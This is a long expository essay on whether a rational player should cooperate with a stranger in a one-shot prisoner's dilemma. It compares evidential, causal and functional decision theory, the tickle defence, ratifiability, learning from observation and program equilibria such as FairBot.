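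This can matter a great deal with a stranger. Suppose a player thinks there is a 0.3 chance that he runs her procedure, and otherwise treats him as another draw from the urn with a uniform prior. Then g is 0.3 + 0.7/3, or about 0.53, which is just enough for an EDT player to cooperate in the standard table. If the urn reflects only common temperament or upbringing, an FDT player counts only the 0.3, so she defects. She therefore needs to know where the correlation comes from as well as how large it is.

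She also faces a more basic difficulty, which is that her function has only one correct output, so to imagine it giving another she must suppose something mathematically false. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, points out that in ordinary mathematics anything follows from a falsehood. If the function outputs "defect", supposing that it outputs "cooperate" would imply both that the twin cooperates and that he doesn't. Yudkowsky and Soares regard this as a technical problem, since mathematicians reason sensibly about conjectures that may turn out to be impossible. But they offer no general method, and they call working out such dependencies from evidence perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

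In *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020), Benjamin Levinstein and Nate Soares have a player who follows functional decision theory (FDT) cooperate with a twin who runs "a close approximation" of her algorithm. *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners’ Dilemma* objects that they don't explain why an approximation is enough. Real agents have limited time and computing power, so two followers of FDT would each approximate the ideal in a slightly different way and, strictly speaking, compute different functions. If one player imagines her function giving a different output, the other player's output stays the same, so she defects. Under an evidential version of the theory, which conditions on the output instead of intervening on it, she cooperates if the two players are similar enough.

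The players might need to share only the small part of their reasoning that handles this game. The post argues that they would then have to divide up their reasoning in exactly the same way, which seems unlikely. A commenter on the post thinks this takes the diagrams too literally, because they are practical models of what happens when an agent decides, and an agent may draw them however works best. That is reasonable, but the player must still decide how alike two procedures have to be. Nearly every stranger shares her procedure if she describes it as "read a payoff table and choose", but nobody does if she includes every step.

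The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that there is no real fact about which algorithm a physical process carries out, and that FDT makes rational choice depend on arbitrarily small changes in the world. In the standard table, the advice to an EDT player changes only when the chance of a match falls to 75%, while the advice to an FDT player could change as soon as the stranger's procedure differs from hers by one step. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* avoids this sudden change by treating an 80% correlation between decisions as an 80% chance that the other player's choice follows hers. But this treats the lesion's correlation the same as the copy's, unless something else first distinguishes them.

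### What a player unsure of the theory might do

CDT players still reject the fifth premise, and EDT players still accept it. FDT players accept it only when the correlation comes from a shared procedure, and they can't yet say how much of their correlation with most strangers does. According to *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026), decades of debate have produced no consensus between EDT and CDT, so a player may reasonably be unsure which to follow.

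MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues suggest in *The Evidentialist's Wager* that she should hedge. If she finds both theories fairly plausible, but much more is at stake according to one of them, she should do what that theory recommends.

With a single stranger, the calculation is short. By EDT's standard, cooperating gains her bg − c, and by CDT's it loses her c. If she gives EDT a probability of e and CDT the rest, and weighs gains and losses equally under both, she should cooperate when e(bg − c) is more than (1 − e)c. This simplifies to

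e × g > c/b.

Her doubts about EDT therefore have the same effect as a weaker correlation. In the standard table, she should cooperate with an exact copy if e is above 0.5, but with a stranger for whom g is 0.6 only if e is above 0.83. If she also gives FDT some probability f, she can add to the left-hand side f times the chance that the stranger runs her procedure.

The method assumes that she can measure the stakes under rival theories on a common scale, and she may doubt that too. It also allows theories she hardly believes to have a large effect on what she should do. In Lewis's game, it implies that a player with the uniform exchangeable prior should cooperate even if she is 99% confident in CDT and gives EDT the other 1%.

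## Does the correlation survive what a player knows when choosing?

A player's g may be large under her prior, but nobody chooses from her prior alone. By the time she meets the stranger, she has usually seen how other people behave and knows something about her own character. Premise 4 requires that enough correlation remain after she accounts for all this.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a coin with an unknown bias. If the first toss lands heads, the second is more likely to land heads too, although neither toss affects the other. But someone who already knows that the coin lands heads 70% of the time learns nothing about the second toss from the first. The bias *screens off* one toss from the other, meaning the correlation between them disappears once the bias is known.

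### A shared inclination

Suppose similar upbringings have made the player and the stranger either both trusting or both wary, and she thinks the two equally likely. Trusting people cooperate 90% of the time and wary people 10% of the time. Given their shared inclination, their choices are independent. If she doesn't know which inclination they have, r is 0.82, s is 0.18 and g is 0.64. In the standard table, cooperating is worth 1.64 and defecting 1.36, so an EDT player cooperates.

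Suppose she notices that she is trusting. The stranger must be trusting too, so he has a 90% chance of cooperating whatever she does. Her g is then zero, and defecting is worth 2.8 against 1.8 for cooperating. If she notices that she is wary, defecting is worth 1.2 against 0.2. She should therefore defect in either case, although she would have cooperated if she hadn't known whether she was trusting or wary.

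She needs to be only about 83% sure which inclination she has for g to fall below one half in this example. If she remembered one earlier game in which she cooperated, she would be 90% sure that she is trusting, and g would fall to 0.39. A second such memory would lower it to about 0.08.

### The tickle defence

The philosopher Ellery Eells argued in the early 1980s that a rational player always has enough self-knowledge to remove the correlation. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, explains the idea with a version of Newcomb's problem in which a player's little finger tickles whenever the predictor has put the million in the box. Once she has checked for the tickle, her choice of boxes gives her no further evidence about the money. Eells thought that even without a tickle, a player's knowledge of her own beliefs and desires, which he called a "metatickle",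 would have the same effect.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the argument runs:

1. Whatever makes the players alike affects a rational player's choice only through her beliefs and desires.
2. A rational player knows what she believes and wants.
3. She therefore already has any evidence about the stranger that her choice could give her.

If this is right, g is zero when she chooses, and EDT tells her to defect, as CDT does. Eells's original version also assumed that the players' choices are independent once their common cause is known. In *Common Causes and Decision Theory*, Eells and Sober later defended EDT without that assumption.

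David Lewis accepted that the defence works for fully rational players, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But he pointed out that a partly rational player may be unable to tell how strong her desires are until she acts, or may be influenced by something other than her beliefs and desires. Huttegger replies that the best way to compare two theories is to look at players who can follow them properly. That is reasonable for comparing EDT with CDT, but someone facing a stranger needs to know how much correlation is left given her own imperfect self-knowledge. The defence therefore gives her a reason to lower g, perhaps by a lot, but doesn't prove that it is zero.

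### Ratifiability

Richard Jeffrey, who developed EDT in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), added a further test, ratifiability, in the book's second edition. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, informally describes a ratifiable act as "optimal if chosen". To apply the test, the player imagines that she has finally decided on an act, works out what she would then believe about the stranger, and checks whether another act would look better given those beliefs.

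Write U(B | A) for the expected payoff of doing B, using the beliefs she would have after deciding on A. Then A is ratifiable if U(A | A) is at least as large as U(B | A) for every alternative B. In the standard table:

| | Expected payoff of cooperating | Expected payoff of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| **After deciding to cooperate** | 2r | 1 + 2r |
| **After deciding to defect** | 2s | 1 + 2s |

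Defecting is better by 1 in both rows, so it is the only ratifiable act, even against an exact copy. The test rules out cooperating because a player who had decided to cooperate would be tempted to switch.

An EDT player may question this rule because it makes her compare acts as a CDT player does. To calculate 1 + 2r, she has to imagine defecting while keeping the stranger's chance of cooperating at what it would be if she cooperated. Skyrms notes that the test requires her to separate her acts from the states of the world she can't influence, and that once she has done so, it is simpler to maximise causal expected utility directly. Ratifiability therefore gives her no independent reason to defect if she accepts premise 5.

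Jeffrey's own version of the test also has a problem, which Bas van Fraassen illustrated with two players who sometimes fail to carry out their decisions. Suppose that a player and her clone have both decided to defect, but each cooperates by mistake 5% of the time. Their mistakes are correlated, so the clone has an 80% chance of cooperating if she cooperates, but only about a 1% chance if she defects. Cooperating is then worth 1.6 and defecting about 1.02, even though she already knows what both of them have decided. If the mistakes were independent, the clone would have a 5% chance of cooperating whatever she did, and g would be zero.

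Armendt (1988), in *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*, uses this case against the tickle defence, because a player can know her beliefs and desires without knowing whether she is about to slip. Eells and Sober had answered that decision theory is less appropriate to a player's problem the more such a correlation controls her acts regardless of her deliberation. Armendt objects that deliberation can still have a point when slips are correlated. He seems right, but correlated slips are little help to a player deciding how to treat a stranger, because she can't decide to slip and has no particular reason to think the stranger's slips would coincide with hers.

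### Can deliberation remove the correlation?

Eells and Jeffrey supposed that by the end of deliberation a player would know what she was going to do, and would then learn nothing new from her choice. Huttegger reconstructs a model Skyrms built in the 1980s that casts doubt on this. In the model, the player leans further towards whichever act currently looks better by EDT's standard, and g shrinks to zero as she becomes certain of either act.

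Let x be her probability of cooperating, and suppose g is 3.2x(1 − x). If x starts at one half, g is 0.8, so cooperating looks better and x rises. But as she becomes surer that she will cooperate, g falls. At about x = 0.81, g reaches one half and the two acts look equally good. If x rose any further, defecting would look better and x would fall back. She stays there, inclined to cooperate but unable to settle on it. If x starts below about 0.19, she instead becomes certain that she will defect.

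Huttegger doubts that the player should stop deliberating at a tie. A correlation remains at that point, so she may have more to learn about herself, and if she keeps thinking, g should continue to fall. Defecting then looks better, and she eventually settles on it. Huttegger concludes that EDT and CDT agree as long as the player acts with "integrity", meaning that only her beliefs, desires and decision rule determine her choice. If she thinks that hidden factors also influence it, some correlation may remain.

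He also points out that g doesn't have to reach zero for her to change her mind. How far it must fall depends on the payoffs. In the standard table she needs only enough self-knowledge to bring g below one half, but in Lewis's game, where the payoffs are a thousand dollars and a million dollars, she needs enough to bring it below 0.001.

In a later chapter, *Decision*, Jeffrey models Newcomb's problem as two draws from an urn of unknown composition. As the player thinks, she becomes surer about what the urn contains, much as if she had seen t earlier draws that all favoured the act she is leaning towards. With a uniform prior, g equals 1/(t + 3), which starts at one third and falls below 0.001 only when t exceeds 997.

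Jeffrey uses the same idea against Hofstadter. Once the schoolgirl is almost sure the answer is 39, imagining that she writes 49 should make her think she has slipped, not that the boy will write 49 too. So the chance that he matches her, given her answer, changes as she works, and Hofstadter was wrong to treat it as fixed. Jeffrey does not conclude that the player should defect. He thinks she is finding out which hidden influence is already moving her, not really making a decision.

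This seems too strong for a player who is still working through an argument. She and the stranger may share the conclusion their reasoning leads to, and she can't know that conclusion before she reaches it, however well she knows her premises and desires. An EDT player can reasonably compare her acts while both are still open, using the g she has at that point. The tickle defence is therefore more convincing when the correlation comes from temperament, which she can observe in advance, than when it comes from shared reasoning she hasn't finished.

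### Watching other people play

Other people's choices can also remove the correlation, even if the player knows little about herself. Suppose she has a Beta prior with parameters u and v over the share of people who cooperate, and then watches n people play the same game. Each cooperator adds 1 to u and each defector adds 1 to v, so

g = 1/(u + v + n + 1).

The number who cooperated affects how likely she thinks the stranger is to cooperate, but it doesn't affect g. With a uniform prior and ten observations, g is 1/13, or about 0.08. It is this small because her own choice adds only one observation of the population to the ten she already has.

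| Games watched | g, uniform prior | g, Jeffreys prior | Benefit must exceed this many times the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 3 or 2 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 4 or 3 |
| 10 | 0.077 | 0.083 | 13 or 12 |
| 100 | 0.0097 | 0.0098 | 103 or 102 |

Each further game she watches raises the benefit-to-cost ratio required for cooperation by exactly 1. The two priors imply different amounts of correlation from ignorance before she has watched any games, but almost the same amount after ten, because hardly any correlation is left under either.

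Most people have seen far more than ten others decide whether to do something costly for someone else, though rarely in a true one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Anyone who has also read about experiments with the game has evidence about hundreds of players. So even if a player began with a large g, her observations have probably screened off much of it.

The formula applies only if she considers the games she watched comparable to her own. If they had different stakes or involved different kinds of people, she learns less from them. She might, for example, count fifty such games as only five observations, which would leave g at 1/8 with a uniform prior.

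### Choosing a policy from the prior

An updateless player avoids this loss of correlation by choosing a policy from her prior and following it whatever she later observes. In the earlier game, where cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 4, a player with the uniform prior expected 2.67 from cooperating and 2.33 from defecting. If the updateless player counts her policy as a draw from the same urn as other people's choices, these are also the expected payoffs of always cooperating and always defecting, averaged over everything she might observe. She therefore chooses to always cooperate.

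Suppose she then watches ten people play, and seven of them cooperate. By her current beliefs, the stranger has a 69% chance of cooperating if she cooperates and 62% if she defects. Her expected payoff is now about 2.77 from cooperating and 3.46 from defecting. An ordinary EDT player would defect, while the updateless player cooperates even though her current estimate of the payoff is 0.69 lower.

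She can say that she would have wanted to commit to this policy before seeing any games. There is also an argument that an EDT player who updates on her observations can count the same evidence twice. Suppose she gives a mathematical statement a 50% chance of being true, and a calculator that is right 99% of the time outputs "true". Someone offers her a bet that wins $1 if the statement is true and loses $1,000 if it is false. At 99% confidence she should refuse, because she would lose about $9 on average.

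Now suppose the universe contains N copies of her with similar calculators, that every copy who sees the same report makes the same choice, and that she cares about their total winnings. If the statement is true, 0.99N copies saw this report and would win $1 each. If it is false, only 0.01N copies saw it and would lose $1,000 each. Using her updated probabilities, she calculates

0.99 × 0.99N − 0.01 × 0.01N × 1,000 ≈ 0.88N,

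so she accepts a terrible bet. The report has counted once in raising her confidence to 99%, and again in the number of copies who saw it. If she uses her original 50% instead, the expected result is a loss of about $4.50 for each of the N copies, and she refuses. The argument concludes that an EDT player should start from her prior and let the calculation itself take account of what she has seen.

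This is a good argument for a player who cares about all her copies, but the double counting arises only because she adds up their winnings. A player who cares only about her own payoff against one stranger doesn't add them up. Suppose there are two copies of her, and only the first has a working button. Pressing it takes 1 from the first copy's payoff and adds 2 to the second's. While neither knows which copy she is, both have reason to press. Once the first copy learns she is the first, she has reason to press only if she still cares about the second, or about keeping to the policy she would have chosen earlier.

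### The price of ignoring evidence

If the player has watched a thousand people and all of them defected, following the original policy and cooperating is worth about 0.01 in this game, while defecting is worth about 1. She could instead adopt a policy that responds to evidence, such as cooperating unless nearly everyone has defected. But then she needs to know how likely a stranger who had seen the same games would be to respond as she does, and she can't work that out from a prior over single choices.

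The choice of prior also matters more for an updateless player. A poor prior normally matters less as evidence accumulates, and after ten games the uniform and Jeffreys priors gave nearly the same estimate, but if she never updates, the difference between them remains. If she gains 2.5 times as much from the stranger's cooperation as she loses by cooperating herself, g must exceed 0.4 for cooperation to be rational. She should therefore cooperate under the Jeffreys prior and defect under the uniform prior, however many games she watches.

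She also has to decide which facts to set aside. If she ignores the games she has watched but keeps the fact that the stranger is human, g may stay large. If she sets that fact aside too, g may fall, because she thinks he is like her partly on the grounds that they are both human. Going back to an earlier state of knowledge doesn't always increase the correlation, and it would be arbitrary to choose a state because cooperation is rational in it.

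### What an experienced player can still rely on

A player who does update can still use the argument if she would gain far more from the stranger's cooperation than she would lose by cooperating herself. Starting from a uniform prior, she should still cooperate after a hundred games if the gain is more than 103 times the loss. With payoffs like those in the standard table, she needs a source of correlation that experience hasn't removed.

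The likeliest source is the chance α that the stranger runs her procedure. If he is otherwise another draw from the urn with a uniform prior, then after n games

g = α + (1 − α)/(n + 3).

In the standard table, watching ten games raises the α she needs from one quarter to about 0.46. As the number of games grows, the requirement approaches one half, because her own choice adds almost nothing to what she already knows about people in general.

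This assumes that the games don't reveal what her own procedure will do, but they might. Suppose she believes that 60% of people run it and that the rest cooperate 30% of the time. Then either 72% of people cooperate or only 12% do, and she could tell which from a few dozen games. If those people were in the same position as she is, she would learn what her procedure does before she had finished using it, and the correlation would disappear. But if she has read an argument or seen evidence that they hadn't, their choices don't settle how she will respond to it. Her own past choices may also be a poor guide, since she may have habitually defected before she considered the argument for cooperating. An experienced player can therefore still rely on the correlation if she is working through a new argument or new evidence and has good reason to think that the stranger is working through it too.

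## What happens if the players misjudge or disagree about the correlation?

A player may wrongly believe that a new argument links her choice to a stranger's. Because g comes from her own beliefs, she can calculate it correctly without any evidence about him, even if those beliefs are unreasonable. EDT therefore supports the claim that cooperating is rational for a player whose g is 0.6, but not the much stronger claim that she has good reason to have a g of 0.6.

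It is also unclear what would make a g of 0.6 correct. The stranger's procedure will lead him to one particular choice, and anyone who knew both players' choices would not need g. Some facts are still relevant. If she chose 0.6 because she thought there was a 60% chance that he runs her procedure, her figure is badly off if only one stranger in ten does. One could also look at many such encounters, each with a new argument, and compare how often the other player cooperated when someone in her position cooperated and when that person defected. A good estimate of g should be close to the difference between those two rates, but nobody has these data for a single meeting over an unfamiliar argument.

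### Estimates that nothing tests

To find g, the player has to estimate both r and s, but she makes only one choice. As with the embedded agents that always defected, nothing corrects her beliefs about the act she avoids. Two people can therefore predict everything that happens equally well and still disagree about what would have happened if she had made the other choice.

Suppose Alice and Bob are computer programs that have read each other's code, but each is too complex for the other to simulate. Alice considers binding herself to a rule that would let them cooperate. She expects, from patterns she has noticed in other programs, that Bob would respond badly, so she decides against it. Bob considers the same rule and concludes from his own experience of programs that he would have cooperated if she had adopted it. They both defect, although both wanted to cooperate. Because Alice never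 adopts the rule, she never sees how Bob would have responded to it, and she may make the same forecast next time. Strangers who can't read each other's code have even less evidence for predicting each other's responses.

Even an ideal learner can have this problem. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. It works like a betting market in which bettors who predict well gain influence as the answers come in. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* considers an agent that uses a logical inductor to choose between getting 5 and getting 10. An influential bettor might bet that the agent would get nothing if it chose the 10. The agent then takes the 5, so the bet is called off and the bettor loses no influence. The same thing can happen every time the agent faces the choice.

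Two logical inductors can each believe forever that if it cooperated, the other would defect, even as their probabilities for ordinary mathematical statements become arbitrarily accurate. This happens only with certain starting beliefs, so it proves that good reasoners can get stuck in this belief but doesn't show that they usually do.

### Which mistakes does experience correct?

Game theorists have long studied similar errors. Levine and Fudenberg (1993), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, described players whose beliefs are right about everything that happens in play but may be wrong about situations that play never reaches. Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026), in *Unintended Consequences*, apply a similar idea to beliefs about the effects of one's own acts. They imagine a tribe that performs a ritual every morning to make the sun rise. Since nobody dares to skip the ritual, nobody finds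 out that the sun would rise without it. They contrast the tribe with a governor who offers a bounty for dead cobras. People start breeding cobras, and he soon sees his mistake.

A player who believes in a correlation could be in either position. Suppose she meets a long series of strangers, 60% of whom cooperate whatever she does.

| What she believes | What she does | What she then sees |
|---|---|---|
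| r = 0.9, s = 0.2 | cooperates | fewer cooperators than she expected |
| r = 0.6, s = 0 | cooperates | exactly what she expected |

If she thinks that r is 0.9, she discovers her mistake, as the governor did. If she thinks that s is 0, she believes, like the tribe, that every stranger would defect if she did, so she never defects and loses 1 in every game. Underestimating the correlation can last too. If r is 0.9 and s is 0.1, but she believes both are 0.1, she always defects and averages 1.2 when she could have averaged 1.8.

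Halpern and colleagues also show that a player who considers only false hypotheses may never settle on one act. Suppose that half of all strangers cooperate whatever she does, but she considers only two possibilities: r = 0.95 with s = 0.4, which favours cooperating, and r = 0.5 with s = 0.2, which favours defecting. While she defects, she sees a cooperation rate of 0.5, which is closer to 0.4 than to 0.2, so she becomes more inclined to cooperate. Once she cooperates, the same rate is far below 0.95 and matches the second hypothesis, so she soon goes back to defecting. If she always takes the act that currently looks better, she will switch back and forth forever.

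*Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Formenti, 2026) studies large anonymous populations and proves that mistaken beliefs can sustain fewer patterns of play when players get more informative feedback. If the player who believes that s is 0 could see how other people's games turned out, she would find that many defectors had met cooperators. But as she watches more games, her own choice becomes weaker evidence about what the next stranger will do, so the information that corrects her estimate of g may also remove the correlation.

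### Disagreement without a mistake

Two players can have different values of g even if they agree on every probability. Suppose Alice and Bob both assign these probabilities to the four outcomes:

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice cooperates** | 0.5 | 0 |
| **Alice defects** | 0.4 | 0.1 |

If Alice cooperates, Bob certainly does too, and if she defects, he still does so with probability 0.8. Her g is only 0.2. If Bob cooperates, Alice does so with probability 0.56, and if he defects, she never does, so his g is 0.56. In the standard table, EDT then tells Bob to cooperate and Alice to defect. Each player's g is the covariance of the two choices divided by the variance of that player's own choice. Bob was very likely to cooperate anyway, so his defecting would be big news about Alice. (If each knew that the other had done this calculation, they would no longer assign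 these probabilities.)

Evidence can produce the same asymmetry. Finnveden's *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* describes three people in a circle who can each pay $1 to send $10 to the person on their right. Before choosing, each usually learns whether the person on her right has paid. Her own choice is then weak evidence about that person's choice, but still good evidence about the choice of the person on her left. Nobody has made a mistake. All three may still pay, because each takes her own payment as evidence that the person on her left will pay her.

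A prisoner's dilemma has no third person to complete the circle. If Bob's choice gives him no evidence about Alice's, he has no evidential reason to cooperate, however much evidence her choice gives her about his.

### Can the players reach agreement?

Alice would find it hard to work out Bob's estimate of the correlation as well as her own. He is as complicated as she is, and she would still have to guess how he would respond to something she may never do.

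Talking seems more promising. Robert Aumann proved that perfectly rational people who start with the same prior can't knowingly go on disagreeing. According to *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), this holds even if they can communicate only a limited amount. But the theorem doesn't help if they start with different priors, and experience may have done little to bring together their priors about choices that weren't made.

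The players also have to interpret what they hear. Suppose Alice tells Bob, "If you say coconut, I will cooperate." Bob now knows that she is the kind of program that produces this sentence. To decide whether such a program would keep its word, he has to judge what it would do in different circumstances, and his answer may differ from hers. This problem is probably less serious for two humans than for two programs with unrelated origins, because people understand one another partly through a shared language, similar brains and a long history of dealing with one another.

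Alice and Bob could also pool the rules of thumb behind their estimates, test them on many questions that get answered, and keep the ones that predict best. This is sensible, but it assumes that those rules also work on questions that don't get answered.

Disagreement is easier to resolve when it concerns a discoverable fact. In another of Finnveden's examples, two people can each pay $1 to send the other $3, so paying is worthwhile only if g exceeds one third. Each can press a button that reveals whether g is 0.5 or 0.1. If they think the two values are equally likely, g averages 0.3, and each expects to lose 10 cents by paying without pressing. If both press and pay only when g is 0.5, each expects to gain 25 cents minus the cost of pressing. Even if Alice thinks there is only a 10% chance that g is 0.5, she expects to gain 5 cents before that cost, so they can still cooperate if the button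 is cheap enough.

For example, the button might reveal which algorithm the other person uses. Finnveden also considers a person who already knows both algorithms but is unsure how strongly to connect them, and warns that treating the answer as ordinary evidence leads to strange problems. Alice and Bob's dispute is an example of this second, harder case.

### Learning by trying

Alice could test her estimates by occasionally cooperating at random. If Bob can read or observe her, this may show her that he responds well to cooperation. With a stranger who can't, the test doesn't measure the correlation she is interested in, because she expected that correlation on the basis of the link between her reasoning and her act, and randomising breaks that link. Suppose she plays against exact copies of herself, and every player privately rolls a die to decide when to experiment. When her die tells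 her to cooperate, her copy's die usually doesn't, so the copy defects. She would conclude that g is about zero, even though their reasoning always leads to the same choice.

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, describe learners that don't have to randomise. Each learner considers many hypotheses, and each hypothesis recommends an act and promises a reward. The learner keeps testing any hypothesis that promises more than it expects to get, and rejects the hypothesis only if the rewards fall short of that promise. The hypothesis "cooperate and get 2" passes the test if the other learner cooperates in the same rounds. The paper proves that two such learners can come to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, although each cares only about the current round.

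Under the theorem, the players can also end up in any other pattern of play that gives each of them more than she could guarantee herself, which is 1 in the standard table. For example, Alice might cooperate in every round and Bob in only 55% of them, which gives her an average of 1.1 and him 2.45. So even this standard of rational learning doesn't single out mutual cooperation. A player who meets a stranger once also has no earlier rounds to learn from.

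A more hopeful reply is that capable reasoners will converge without any special procedure. Perhaps a small set of rules predicts best almost everywhere, so all good reasoners find it and then also agree about what would have followed from choices they didn't make. One such rule is probably that a near copy will do what you do. But the number of possible questions about what two complicated programs would do grows much faster than the number that ever get answered, so more complicated cases may leave plenty of room for disagreement.

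Disagreement about the correlation changes what the players do only if the threshold for cooperating lies between their estimates. Estimates of 0.55 and 0.95 both favour cooperating in the standard table, as do estimates of 0.01 and 0.95 in Lewis's game, where the stakes are a thousand dollars against a million.

### What a mistake costs

If a player's choice is unrelated to the stranger's, cooperating in the standard table earns her exactly 1 less than defecting would, whatever kind of player he is. Over a hundred such games, she loses 100.

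More generally, if g\* is the well-founded value, cooperating is worth 2g\* − 1 more than defecting. By EDT's standard, a player therefore loses 1 by cooperating with an independent stranger, and also loses 1 by defecting against an exact copy. With larger benefits, the two mistakes are no longer equally bad. In Lewis's game, cooperating with an independent player loses a thousand dollars, while defecting against a copy forgoes $999,000. A player in that game still needs some evidence of a correlation to cooperate reasonably, but it can be quite weak.

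### A population of three types

The loss from misjudging the correlation also depends on who else is playing. Suppose a large population of unconditional defectors, unconditional cooperators and followers of the argument is paired at random. The followers all reach the same conclusion, and nobody can tell the types apart. A follower's g is then the share of followers in the population, so a follower who knows this share should cooperate when it is above one half.

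| Population | Type | Average payoff if followers cooperate | Average payoff if followers defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **60% followers, 20% cooperators, 20% defectors** | Followers | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| | Cooperators | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| | Defectors | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| **30% followers, 20% cooperators, 50% defectors** | Followers | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| | Cooperators | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| | Defectors | 2.0 | 1.4 |

Each follower who cooperates gives up 1 to give 2 to whomever she meets. When 60% of people are followers, each follower receives 1.2 on average, for a net gain of 0.2, while each defector gains 1.2 without giving up anything. If followers make up only 30% of the population but cooperate because they think they make up 60%, each receives only 0.6 on average and so loses 0.4, while each defector gains 0.6.

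What the followers should do doesn't depend on the number of unconditional cooperators, since those people cooperate with everyone, but it does depend on how often the followers disagree with each other. Suppose that whatever one follower concludes, another has only a 90% chance of concluding the same. Then even if 60% of people are followers, g is 0.6 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.48, and the followers should defect.

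### Does cooperating with strangers invite exploitation?

One objection to the argument is that cooperating with strangers you can't check invites exploitation. In a single game, a player's willingness to cooperate doesn't tempt the stranger to defect, because he can't see it and defecting gives him a higher payoff either way. But it does raise defectors' payoffs, which may produce more defectors over time.

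Suppose each type's share of the next generation is proportional to its current share times its average payoff. In the population that starts with 60% followers, their share falls to 53% after one generation and 44% after two, at which point they should defect. As the unconditional cooperators die out, the followers' share briefly rises back above one half and they resume cooperating. This makes the defectors so numerous that the followers should never cooperate again.

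Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, prove generally that when preferences are private, the type that is stable under this kind of selection cares partly about its own payoff and partly about doing what would be best if everyone did likewise. How strongly the matching process brings similar types together determines the weight on this second, moral concern. In the standard table, cooperating scores 1 less than defecting by the selfish standard and 1 more by the moral one, so a player cooperates only if the moral weight is above one half. *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022) explains that with random matching, the weight is zero and evolution favours pure selfishness.

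Cooperation can do better if people choose their partners. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) shows how similar types can come to pair up by using visible labels. But a player who can see such a label already has some evidence about her partner. Evolutionary success also does not show that a choice is rational, since a type can spread by doing something an individual has no good reason to do.

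A defender of the argument can reply that evidence of exploitation should lower g. Suppose a player thinks there is a 60% chance that 80% of people are followers and a 40% chance that 20% are. Everyone else cooperates 30% of the time. Her g is 0.56, so she cooperates. If the stranger defects, he was not a follower, and it becomes more likely that only 20% of people are. Her g falls to 0.36, and she defects against the next stranger. She has been exploited once, which reduced her payoff by 1.

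This is a good reply to the charge that she will be exploited forever, but it creates a new difficulty. If her first stranger had cooperated, her g would have risen to about 0.65. Two followers who began with the same prior but met different strangers will choose differently, so each has less reason to treat her own choice as evidence about the other's.

The reply also doesn't help in the first game, because she sees the evidence only after she has chosen. If she had no good grounds for starting at 0.56, her belief was unwarranted, even though cooperating was rational given that belief. Her later losses can correct it only if she plays again and learns what the strangers did. If she could read a stranger's program before choosing, she could decide whether to cooperate based on what she found.

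## What would being able to check the other player add?

Suppose the player and the stranger each write a computer program to play for them. Each program receives the other's code before it moves, and the two moves determine the payoffs in the standard table. A pair of programs is a *program equilibrium* if neither writer could do better by changing only their own program. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term in 2004, but Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard had studied such games in the 1980s.

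### Cooperating with an identical program

A program called CliqueBot cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own, and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets 2. If the stranger submits CliqueBot and the player submits any other program, CliqueBot defects and the player gets at most 1, by defecting too. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium, even though the programs play only once.

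CliqueBot cooperates with an exact copy of itself, as a superrational player would, but it decides by reading the other program's code rather than by treating its own move as evidence about the other's.

A CliqueBot cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, so an extra space in one program's code is enough to make two CliqueBots defect. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that a CliqueBot would defect against a slightly different version written by someone from another community. Conitzer and Oesterheld imagine two charitable funds managed by AI systems. Each system may need code for its own fund's causes, so the programs would differ even if both funds wanted to cooperate. Players who have never communicated are even less likely to write identical programs.

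### Cooperating on proof

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes FairBot, a program that requires much less similarity between the two programs. FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. It looks for proofs in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers that can also be used to prove claims about programs. As long as these axioms prove only true statements, FairBot is what the paper calls *unexploitable*, meaning that it never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

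Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, even though each will cooperate only if it can prove that the other will. This follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Löb's theorem applies to formal systems such as Peano arithmetic. If such a system can prove "if X has a proof, then X is true", then it can also prove X.

For most unproved statements, the system can't prove that the statement is true if it is provable, but it can prove this about FairBots cooperating, because a proof that they will cooperate makes them cooperate. Suppose the player and the stranger have written their FairBots differently. Let A be the statement that her program cooperates with his, and B the statement that his cooperates with hers.

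1. If A has a proof, his program finds it and cooperates, so B is true.
2. If B has a proof, her program finds it and cooperates, so A is true.
3. A proof of "A and B" would give a proof of each, so if "A and B" has a proof, then "A and B" is true.
4. The system can establish all this from the two programs' code. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove "A and B".
5. Each program finds the proof it needs, and both cooperate.

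*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) outlines why step 4 works, using a sentence that refers to itself: "If this sentence has a proof, both programs cooperate." Suppose the sentence has a proof. The system can then also prove that it has one, and the two together yield a proof that both programs cooperate. That proof would make them cooperate. So if the sentence has a proof, both programs cooperate. This conclusion is the sentence itself, so the sentence has now been proved, and both programs cooperate.

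The two FairBots can be written in different programming languages and can even use somewhat different formal systems. Neither programmer needs to know in advance what the other's code looks like.

A real program has to stop searching for a proof at some point. Critch and colleagues consider two programs that each defect unless they find a proof, at most k characters long, that the other will cooperate. They prove that the two programs will cooperate with each other if k is large enough. When the researchers put this case to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, around 95% guessed that both programs would defect.

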